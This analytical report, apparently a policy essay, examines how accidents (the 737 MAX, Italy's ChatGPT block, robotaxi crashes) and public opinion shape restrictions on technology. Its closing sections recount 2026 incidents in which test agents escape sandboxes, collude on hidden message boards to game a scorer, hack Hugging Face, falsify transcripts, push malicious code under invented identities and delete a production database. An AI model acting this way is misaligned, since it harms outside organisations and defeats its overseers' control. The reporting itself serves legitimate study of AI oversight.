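Waymo might have grown even faster without Cruise's accident, or it might have picked up Cruise's customers. Nobody can tell which, with only one large rival and no comparison group. Uber's programme was also already losing a great deal of money before its accident. Still, neither case supports the idea that one company's failure sets back a whole technology.

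### The order in which countries grounded the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air plane crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

After the first crash, no major authority grounded the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. In an internal analysis dated December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials expected Boeing to have new software ready before the next crash.

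After the second crash, the groundings came in this order:

- 11 March: China, then Indonesia
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, among others
- 13 March: Canada, then the United States

Regulators cleared the plane in almost the opposite order. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Canada and Europe followed in January 2021, and China waited until December 2021.

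The FAA's delay in grounding the MAX probably had something to do with protecting an American manufacturer, but the agency also had a more respectable reason. It said it had no evidence linking the two crashes until satellite data showed that the flight paths were similar. China acted solely because two new planes of the same model had crashed shortly after take-off. Its airlines flew about a quarter of the MAX fleet, so the grounding was costly for them, although Beijing was also in a trade dispute with Washington at the time. After the first dozen or so countries had acted, the rest were partly reacting to each other, because an authority that let the plane fly when its neighbours didn't would have had a hard time explaining a third crash.

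The grounding stopped nearly 390 planes from carrying passengers, but it had little effect on air travel overall. Airlines cancelled some flights and kept older planes in service, and worldwide air travel still grew by about 4% in 2019. It is impossible to know how the grounding would have affected air travel in its second year, because the pandemic sharply reduced flying anyway.

In the Lion Air crash, arguably the most useful part of this case, the same fault had already killed 189 people and led to a change to a manual. Regulators could blame that crash on maintenance or pilot error, which became much harder after the second crash. A first serious agent failure may be treated the same way, especially if the company that deployed the agent had configured it badly.

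### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Of these cases, the Italian one involved the technology most similar to AI agents, though its cause was the least relevant to them. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It could act this quickly because its president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the rest of the authority ratified the order on 8 April.

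The leak prompted the order but wasn't the main reason for it. In a later decision, Garante Privacy (2024) listed among its original objections that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant the service for users over 13. Nobody had accused ChatGPT of acting on its own. OpenAI, not the authority, blocked users in Italy in response to the order, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

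Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the conditions for ending the block, which were mostly paperwork. OpenAI had until 30 April to explain how it used personal data, choose a different legal basis for training on it, let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. The harder requirements had later deadlines, with a plan for real age verification due by the end of May and the system itself by the end of September. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. The authority had in effect lifted the block in exchange for promises, and many shutdown orders against agents would probably end the same way.

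Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the regulator's later €15 million fine against OpenAI. The judges decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The annulment leaves open what European authorities could do to an agent today, but in this case the regulator's quick provisional order changed the product far more than its slow final order did.

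#### What the block did to programmers

The block also created a natural experiment, because Italian programmers suddenly lost ChatGPT while their neighbours kept it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and which publicly records what they do each day. Their method, difference-in-differences, amounts to a subtraction:

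effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

The second bracket removes anything that affected all the countries, such as programmers winding down before Easter. The method assumes that, without the block, Italians would have changed in the same way as everyone else.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), written in April 2023 while Italy's block on ChatGPT was still in force, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. This finding circulated widely. The paper measured output as the chance that a user would publish a software release on a given day, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day. The Italian group had roughly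 960 people, so the drop amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

The economists later dropped the claim. Their replacement paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. Users closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests), but less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did more. They were about 10% more likely to be active during the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank.

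Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had been giving them mistakes they couldn't spot. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They also acknowledge that it may just have been a distraction. To check that the result didn't come from an unusual week, they ran the same comparison for the days just before the block and for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no block, and found no similar pattern.

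In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found instead that Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the block and then returned to normal. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, covering eight before the block, four during it and four after. They matched Italian users with French and Portuguese users who had similar records, and measured output by counting new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. Output from Italian novices, the newest quarter of users, fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after access came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

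One study found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and the other found that they did much worse. The first study's four-day window may have been too short to show a loss, but this is a weak explanation because Bonabi and colleagues already found a drop of about 8% in the first week. They found a clear drop only in the first and fourth weeks, which is a little odd for a block that lasted all four. The studies also differ in their comparison countries, their definition of a beginner and their measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy, whereas Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe. For now, the safest reading is that the overall effect was between nothing and a modest loss, and that it is unknown whether the block helped or hurt beginners.

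Evasion makes the block's true effect harder to measure. According to the 2023 paper, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the block, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. These figures don't prove that people got back into ChatGPT, but many very likely did. Both teams treat evasion as a reason to think that losing ChatGPT has a larger effect than they estimated.

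Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid such tools on company devices. A national order to shut down an agent would therefore most affect companies that follow their own IT rules, and least affect private users at home.

These studies measured people's output rather than adoption. They also concern a chatbot that was four months old, and GitHub's own coding assistant remained available throughout. Taking away an agent that runs part of a company's work in 2026 could be much more disruptive, but the company might also be able to switch to another agent the same day.

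### Seventeen events and the wrong yardstick

Abraham and colleagues studied 17 events in the history of self-driving cars: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches. For each event, they used a t-test to check whether the average in the six months after it differed from the average in the six months before by more than chance would explain. Because running 17 tests can produce flukes, they applied a correction for multiple comparisons.

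None of the 17 changes was statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues give individual figures for seven, measured in standard deviations of the monthly series:

| Event | Date | Change after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
| First US federal policy on automated vehicles | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| Second US federal policy | September 2017 | +1.97 |
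| Fatal Uber crash | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Waymo goes driverless in San Francisco | March 2022 | +0.37 |
| Cruise pauses operations | October 2023 | +0.37 |

After the correction, all seven had a p-value of 0.705, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Abraham and colleagues also predicted the direction of the effect correctly for only six of the 17 events. Of the nine they expected to push the numbers up, three did, four pushed them down and two did neither. Of the eight they expected to push the numbers down, three did, four pushed them up and one did neither.

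This finding is about the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, so it doesn't show that accidents have no effect on self-driving cars. The database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. The count depends on how many cars are on the road, how often they fail and whether journalists cover the failures. Adoption affects only the number of cars, and the count doesn't separate that from the other two factors.

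Cruise shows how poorly the incident series can track use. When its cars disappeared from the road and its collision reports fell to almost zero, the series rose by 0.37 standard deviations, or roughly two extra incidents in half a year, because the press was writing about self-driving cars. Over the whole period covered by both sources, the correlation between the database and California's mandatory collision reports was only 0.12. Abraham and colleagues make this mismatch one of the main points of their paper, so anyone who reads the 17 tests as evidence about use is misreading it.

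Even as a study of incident reports, the paper had little chance of detecting a change. With six months of data on each side of an event and typical monthly variation, a change would need to be about 1.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant, even before the correction. That is more than one extra incident a month, when the average was about 0.6. Some of the windows also overlap. About two months in the autumn of 2016, for example, count as "after" both the Tesla crash and the first federal policy.

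Abraham and colleagues suggest another reason for the null result, that companies react so fast that the six months after a crash include both the shock and the response. Uber, for example, stopped testing at once, so the months after its crash look calm. This explanation fits the cases, but the data are too limited to distinguish it from noise. A proper test would use monthly data on rides, miles or permits to compare companies that had an accident with companies that didn't.

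### Why most of the limits stayed narrow

The number of deaths doesn't determine how broad a restriction is. Regulators grounded one aircraft model, the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people, while the Three Mile Island accident, which caused no immediate deaths, delayed every new reactor in the United States.

How widely restrictions apply seems to depend most on whether officials can confine the fault to a particular product or company. The MAX had flight-control software that older 737s lacked, so other 737s could keep flying. A Cruise car dragged someone and the company's managers weren't honest about it, but neither problem involved Waymo. At Three Mile Island, the problems included confusing control rooms and poor training, which were common to plants all over the country, so nobody could be sure that other reactors were different. No single firm or program could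 adequately explain the flash crash, so the SEC wrote a rule for everyone but limited it to a few minutes of extreme behaviour.

A fault in an agent could be confined to one business, as when a shop gives its agent poorly chosen permissions. But a fault in the underlying model may be present in thousands of products from unrelated companies, and to them a restriction on that one model would feel like a blanket restriction. The developer would also struggle to prove that its next model is free of the problem.

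Existing powers also helped authorities act without waiting for a new law. California could suspend a permit, aviation authorities could ground a plane, and the Italian authority could limit data processing. Such powers usually apply to a particular company or product. Most agents need no licence to operate, so an authority that wants to act quickly may have to use privacy, consumer or financial law, as Italy did.

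The response to an accident also depends on how much activity a ban would stop. Grounding the MAX hurt airlines, but they had thousands of other planes. A ban on automated trading would have shut down most of the stock market, and no one in authority seriously tried to impose one. This suggests that a blanket limit on agents becomes less likely as more businesses depend on them, so an early accident could set the technology back more than a worse one five years later.

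A narrow restriction also works only if there is someone to enforce it against. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfakes, the fake images and videos of real people that anyone can make with free software. Of the cars, they write, "When a regulator called, someone answered." For deepfakes, a new TikTok policy in August 2020 was followed by a significant drop in their measure of risk, but broad measures such as the EU's AI Act were followed by no drop or by a rise. These results again rely on media reports, so the exact effects deserve little trust, but the general point is sound. An agent that a large company hosts on its own servers resembles a robotaxi. An agent that runs on a freely downloadable model on someone's own computer is more like a deepfake tool, because there is no central operator to receive a shutdown order.

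These few cases were included because they are famous, and they are famous partly because governments responded. Accidents that led to no response are missing, so the cases can't show how often accidents lead to restrictions. There may be many such accidents. Regulators did not ground the aircraft after the Lion Air crash, and the US federal safety regulator closed its investigation of the 2016 Tesla crash without ordering a recall. Most of the cases are also American, and most come from industries that already had a specialised regulator with inspectors.

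The entries in the table also depend on judgement. Restricting the 737 MAX took either one day or 133, depending on which crash you count from. Three Mile Island counts as a blanket case only because of the pause in licences. If it does count, one of the six accidents led to something like a blanket restriction. The six aren't a random sample, but even if they were, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%.

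## Surveys and experiments on how people react to AI failures

In most of the accident cases, officials acted before anyone had asked the public what it wanted, but politicians usually look for some sign of voter support before they pass a new law. Experiments show that people quickly lose trust in software once they see it make mistakes. It's much less clear that losing trust makes them want legal limits on it.

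### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this loss of trust its usual name. In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They read the files of real past applicants and predicted the percentile of each one's performance among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same data.

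One group first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answers. Another group made 15 predictions of their own, a third saw both sets, and a fourth skipped this stage. Then everyone had to choose whose predictions would count for ten more applicants, their own or the model's. Each one within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar. *An example data analysis* recalculates the results from the original data:

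| What people saw first | Number of people | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 65% |
| Their own predictions | 90 | 63% |
| The model's predictions | 90 | 26% |
| Both | 90 | 23% |

Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, the model's were more accurate, off by about 23 percentiles on average compared with about 27 for their own. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

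Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the model's predictions and another person's. They also found it when people ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

Some of the drop may be a sensible correction. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They also greatly overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 states right when the real figure was about two. But seeing the model's errors clearly lowered their confidence in the model, while seeing their own errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves.

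Participants in the experiment watched a series of ordinary, harmless errors, whereas most people would learn about a major agent failure from a single alarming news report. Participants also decided only what to use themselves, and someone who gives up a shopping agent may not want to forbid other people from having one.

The word "aversion" also suggests that people are making a mistake. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. After a serious agent failure, nobody may know whether the agent is still better than a person, so avoiding it could be reasonable.

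### Later results and how long the effect lasts

Other researchers later repeated the airline task with 438 people recruited online. 67% of people chose the model when they hadn't seen any forecasts, and 47% did after seeing its record and their own, compared with 54% and 42% in the original study. The effect is therefore real, but it was only 12 to 20 percentage points in this task, compared with about 40 in the admissions study. When the researchers gave people only 12 seconds to decide, almost 56% chose the model even after seeing its errors, apparently because they trusted their own forecasts less. Busy office workers might also keep using an agent that has made mistakes.

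Two experiments suggest that lost trust can return. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues), people predicted share prices over 40 rounds, helped by an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. As they learned how poor their own guesses were, they became less averse to the algorithm. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. A single error sharply reduced trust in the AI adviser, but an explanation afterwards restored it, sometimes to above its starting level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

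The simulation ran for three rounds in one sitting, so it can't show how people feel months later, and no participant lost their savings. The results still suggest that regular users may recover their trust faster than people who have only read about an incident, because regular users get new evidence every day and the others may remember only the headline.

The general dislike of AI also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded to AI slightly less favourably than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. The gap was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business. Many of the experiments involved no AI failure, so people could have become comfortable with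 AI in general and still react badly when it goes wrong.

A second review, of 163 studies, explains why reactions differ between tasks. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), it found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. They tend to accept it for detecting fraud, for example, but resist it in job interviews. The two reviews' findings on robots conflict. *Not all AI is created equal* reports the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas the second review found that people liked tangible robots more than intangible algorithms. Neither is therefore a reliable basis for predicting whether a delivery robot or a payments agent would cause more outrage.

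#### Failures by the usual decision-maker

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) studied a question closer to policy in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. In the first of their two studies, 594 Americans read about a state commission that was reviewing college admissions. Either a human officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would later drop out. Some participants read that people normally did this job, and others that algorithms did. They rated how serious and worrying the failure was from 1 to 6.

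When humans were the norm, people judged the algorithm's failure more harshly than the human's, with scores of 5.01 and 4.23, a gap of 0.78. When algorithms were the norm, the gap shrank to 0.31, mostly because people judged the human more harshly, raising that score to 4.60. The algorithm's score fell only slightly, to 4.91.

If that result carries over to agents, their failures won't seem much less serious as agents become common, but people may be less inclined to replace them. When algorithms were the norm, participants' recommendations for the future were even biased against humans who had made errors. This fits what happened after earlier accidents, when governments rarely banned something that much of the economy already relied on. However, the participants were judging a short fictional case, and agreeing that a college should change its admissions system had no consequences for them.

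### Who gets the blame after a crash

Accidents with self-driving cars are closer to a major AI incident because someone can get hurt. In an experiment published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues told participants about fatal accidents involving cars with two drivers, where the second could correct the first. If only one driver made a mistake, participants put more blame on that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

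Peng Liu and Yong Du found nearly the opposite bias. Their participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human did, partly because crashes caused by automation provoked stronger negative feelings. The two results can both be true if people judge a machine harshly when it fails alone but blame the human when there is one who should have stepped in.

That is roughly what happened after the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which both the software and the supervising employee had failed. Arizona prosecutors charged the employee and decided that the company was not criminally liable. But the governor suspended Uber's tests, so blaming a person doesn't rule out action against the technology.

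Approval rules put a person in the position of that supervisor. Suppose an agent prepares 200 payments and a clerk approves them all, including a fraudulent one. The public may blame the clerk for not reading carefully, and the bank may order more training instead of restricting the agent. An approval rule could therefore weaken demand for further limits after the next failure.

Approval rules could also make people more willing to use agents. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Approving an agent's payments might have a similar effect, though it is not quite the same as adjusting a forecast. In the repeat of the airline study, letting people choose which data the algorithm used made no difference.

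### What people mean when they say they want regulation

Experiments can isolate a cause, but polls are better at measuring how many people want a rule. Support for regulation was high long before the break-in at Hugging Face. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. An incident can't add much to support that is already so high, but it could make people care more about the subject, which a simple question about support wouldn't measure.

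People who favour "regulation" might also want different rules. Some might be satisfied with incident reports, while others might want the government to be able to shut a system down. A poll for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 asked about a much stricter measure, and 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a halt, and the question was about a future technology, so the result is weak evidence of whether people think a shopping agent should ask before it pays.

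Support for approval rules probably depends on whether the survey question mentions the inconvenience. Most people would likely agree that an agent shouldn't spend money without permission, but fewer might agree if told they would have to confirm every small purchase. According to Anthropic's figures, experienced Claude Code users ran the agent with full automatic approval in over 40% of their sessions. These users are mostly programmers and not a cross-section of the public, but their behaviour shows that people can give up a safeguard they might well defend in a survey.

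To measure the effect of the July 2026 incidents, a pollster would need to ask identically worded questions before and after, with separate questions about approval rules, shutdown powers and bans. The samples would also need to be large. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so a rise from 60% to 63% could easily be chance. Even a clear rise could have another cause, such as the election campaign at the time. If interviews were already under way when the news broke, the pollster could compare people interviewed just before and just after, which would be more convincing. Repeating the questions months later would show whether the change lasted.

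The polls on data centres illustrate how easy it is to see a trend that may not exist:

| Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Americans | 44% would welcome a data centre nearby |
| August 2026 | 1,000 American adults | 65% opposed construction in their community |
| November 2026 | Midterm voters | 76% would oppose construction in their community |

The first figure comes from Fortune (2025), the second from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), and the third from an NBC News exit poll cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Opposition may have grown after the July incidents, but these figures can't measure by how much, because the first poll reported who would welcome a data centre, leaving up to 56% opposed or undecided, and the last covered only people who voted. None of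 the three figures is about agents.

### The 56% in the November exit poll

In the same NBC poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called it a "major" factor. The combined 56% is the most quoted figure about AI in the 2026 midterm elections, but reports differ on what the issue was. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers" for what appears to be the same item.

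On any of these wordings, the figure can't show how people react to agent incidents, because the question is double-barrelled, meaning it joins two subjects. A voter worried about the electricity bill and a voter worried about the agents that broke into Hugging Face would both answer "major factor", so the share who had agents in mind could be anything from zero to 56%. The answer also doesn't show whether voters were for or against, since someone who voted for a candidate in order to get a data centre built would count as well.

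In the August survey, respondents explained in their own words why they opposed data centres. Damage to the environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. The survey took place after the Hugging Face break-in, which may have caused some of that distrust, but people could equally distrust AI because they fear for their jobs.

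Voters connect data centres with AI, though. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. These voters opposed data centres in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates. Opposition to a data centre may therefore include anxiety about AI, but the poll can't separate that anxiety from objections to the building itself.

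To show a change, pollsters would also need earlier answers to the same question. Data centres were already an issue in the November 2025 elections, eight months before the break-in, especially in states where companies planned large new ones, according to Fortune. *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* (Edwards-Levy, 2025) explains that CNN's pollsters combine interviews at polling places with thousands from before the election, then adjust the results to match the final vote. This makes the sample more like the electorate, but even a bigger or better exit poll couldn't supply the earlier answers or reveal what voters meant by an ambiguous one.

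Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres or related construction, Talking Points Memo reports. These decisions were binding, so they are stronger evidence than poll answers. They show that many people will restrict the AI industry when they can, at least where they expect to bear the burdens themselves. The measures didn't cover limits on agents, which would affect a service that many voters use.

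Politicians may act on the exit poll before anyone asks voters a better question. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites the poll as a sign that voters gave lawmakers a mandate on AI policy in an election where Democrats won both houses of Congress. A member who already has a bill on agents can use the 56% figure to promote it, whatever the voters had in mind.

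## The agent incidents of 2026 and the companies' own pauses

By the time Americans voted in November, they had seen almost four months of news about AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. Most of these incidents happened while companies were testing their own models. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

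In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Each agent worked in its own test environment and wasn't supposed to reach the internet or other agents. But all of them could install software from a shared store on OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet. The agents learned to leave each other messages in the store and to reach the internet through it.

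OpenAI had missed earlier signs of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled an outage of the store in early July didn't realise how significant this was. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

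The rest took less than two weeks:

- **9 July:** An agent took over an application on another cloud platform, Modal, hoping to find answers there.
- **10 July:** An agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them.
- **11 July:** Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and spread to more servers the next day.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut them off, according to Dubach, who summarises the company's own report.
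- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** An OpenAI security alert went off. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
- **21 July:** OpenAI, which had made the connection the day before, announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

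METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part, though many of the others may never have come across the board.

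The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some refused to join in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until it saw another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, and took that as authorisation. An approval rule offers little protection if agents can approve each other's actions.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automated scorer. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

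The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's account is the best independent evidence available, but OpenAI set many of the terms. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts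 METR evaluated. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. The headcounts are probably about right, but the findings on motive warrant a little more caution.

OpenAI stresses that the test ran without the safeguards in its products. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It also claims that its current monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight, so this last claim may overstate how well it works.

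### Other incidents in testing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) points out that four of the six runs involved were against the same organisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website, and an unreleased research model attacked other outside systems.

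Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. A fourth incident came to light later, and Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. The incidents look more like human error than a machine escaping, but the models still attacked real organisations. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

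Meta's agents also hacked companies after getting internet access by mistake during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In mid-September, Meta was still investigating and had promised to publish more. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* mentions similar disclosures by Google. It also reports that AI agents broke into an Australian government website, but gives no details about whose agents they were or what they took.

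Agents also took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Most of those 10 runs used Mythos 5 and the rest used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, KRDO reports. One agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainers of a public software project to accept malicious code. They refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating the 10 runs, about 8% of the total, as a failure rate for products, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

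#### The murder tip and the visa applications

In October, reports appeared that an Anthropic model had filed visa applications and given false information to the police. Both reports are true, but they describe separate incidents that were smaller than they sound. The Philadelphia police confirmed that on 18 July a model had used a public website to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

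The State Department confirmed 20 visa applications, all too incomplete to process. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and only one to May 2026. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model couldn't use a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there.

### A deletion in ordinary use

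In April, a programming agent took nine seconds to delete the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 through the code editor Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. Customers faced a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor.

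*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records an earlier mistake of the same kind. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Publicity about that deletion evidently didn't prevent the later one.

Different rules would apply to testing and to ordinary use. PocketOS was a deployer, so it could set permissions and rely on a contract. A rule requiring a person to approve irreversible actions might well have saved its database. The same rule for customers' agents would not have protected Hugging Face, because no customer was involved and OpenAI had already forbidden what the agents did. Test incidents call for sealed environments, monitoring and prompt reporting. In October, three American agencies published voluntary practices on such "control incidents", aimed mainly at training and evaluation.

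The two settings aren't completely separate, though. A model that ignores limits in a test may do the same for a customer, even if product safeguards make this much rarer. Test incidents can also harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police.

### What the databases can and can't count

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, ITWeb reports. They include deletions of files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Other counts are far higher. The security company Manifold lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records since 2022, though these include demonstrations by researchers that harmed nobody. Digital Trends, citing Axios, reports that companies and researchers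 are looking into "tens of thousands" of episodes. That figure comes from unnamed sources and mixes ordinary internal tests with actual breaches.

These totals differ so much partly because each compiler decides what counts as an incident. They also depend on what companies look for and choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes one batch of 24 cases, 21 from Anthropic's own safety documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. That probably reflects Anthropic's publishing habits more than its models. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept quiet about. General collections also include few incidents from before a system's release, which is when most of the 2026 incidents happened. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, such cases make up only 2% of the AI Incident Database.

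Delays in disclosure also distort the totals. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports Manifold's findings that companies took a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose an incident, and that only 24% of disclosures fully explained the root cause. The table shows how long some of the 2026 disclosures took.

| Incident | First action | Developer told outsiders | Delay |
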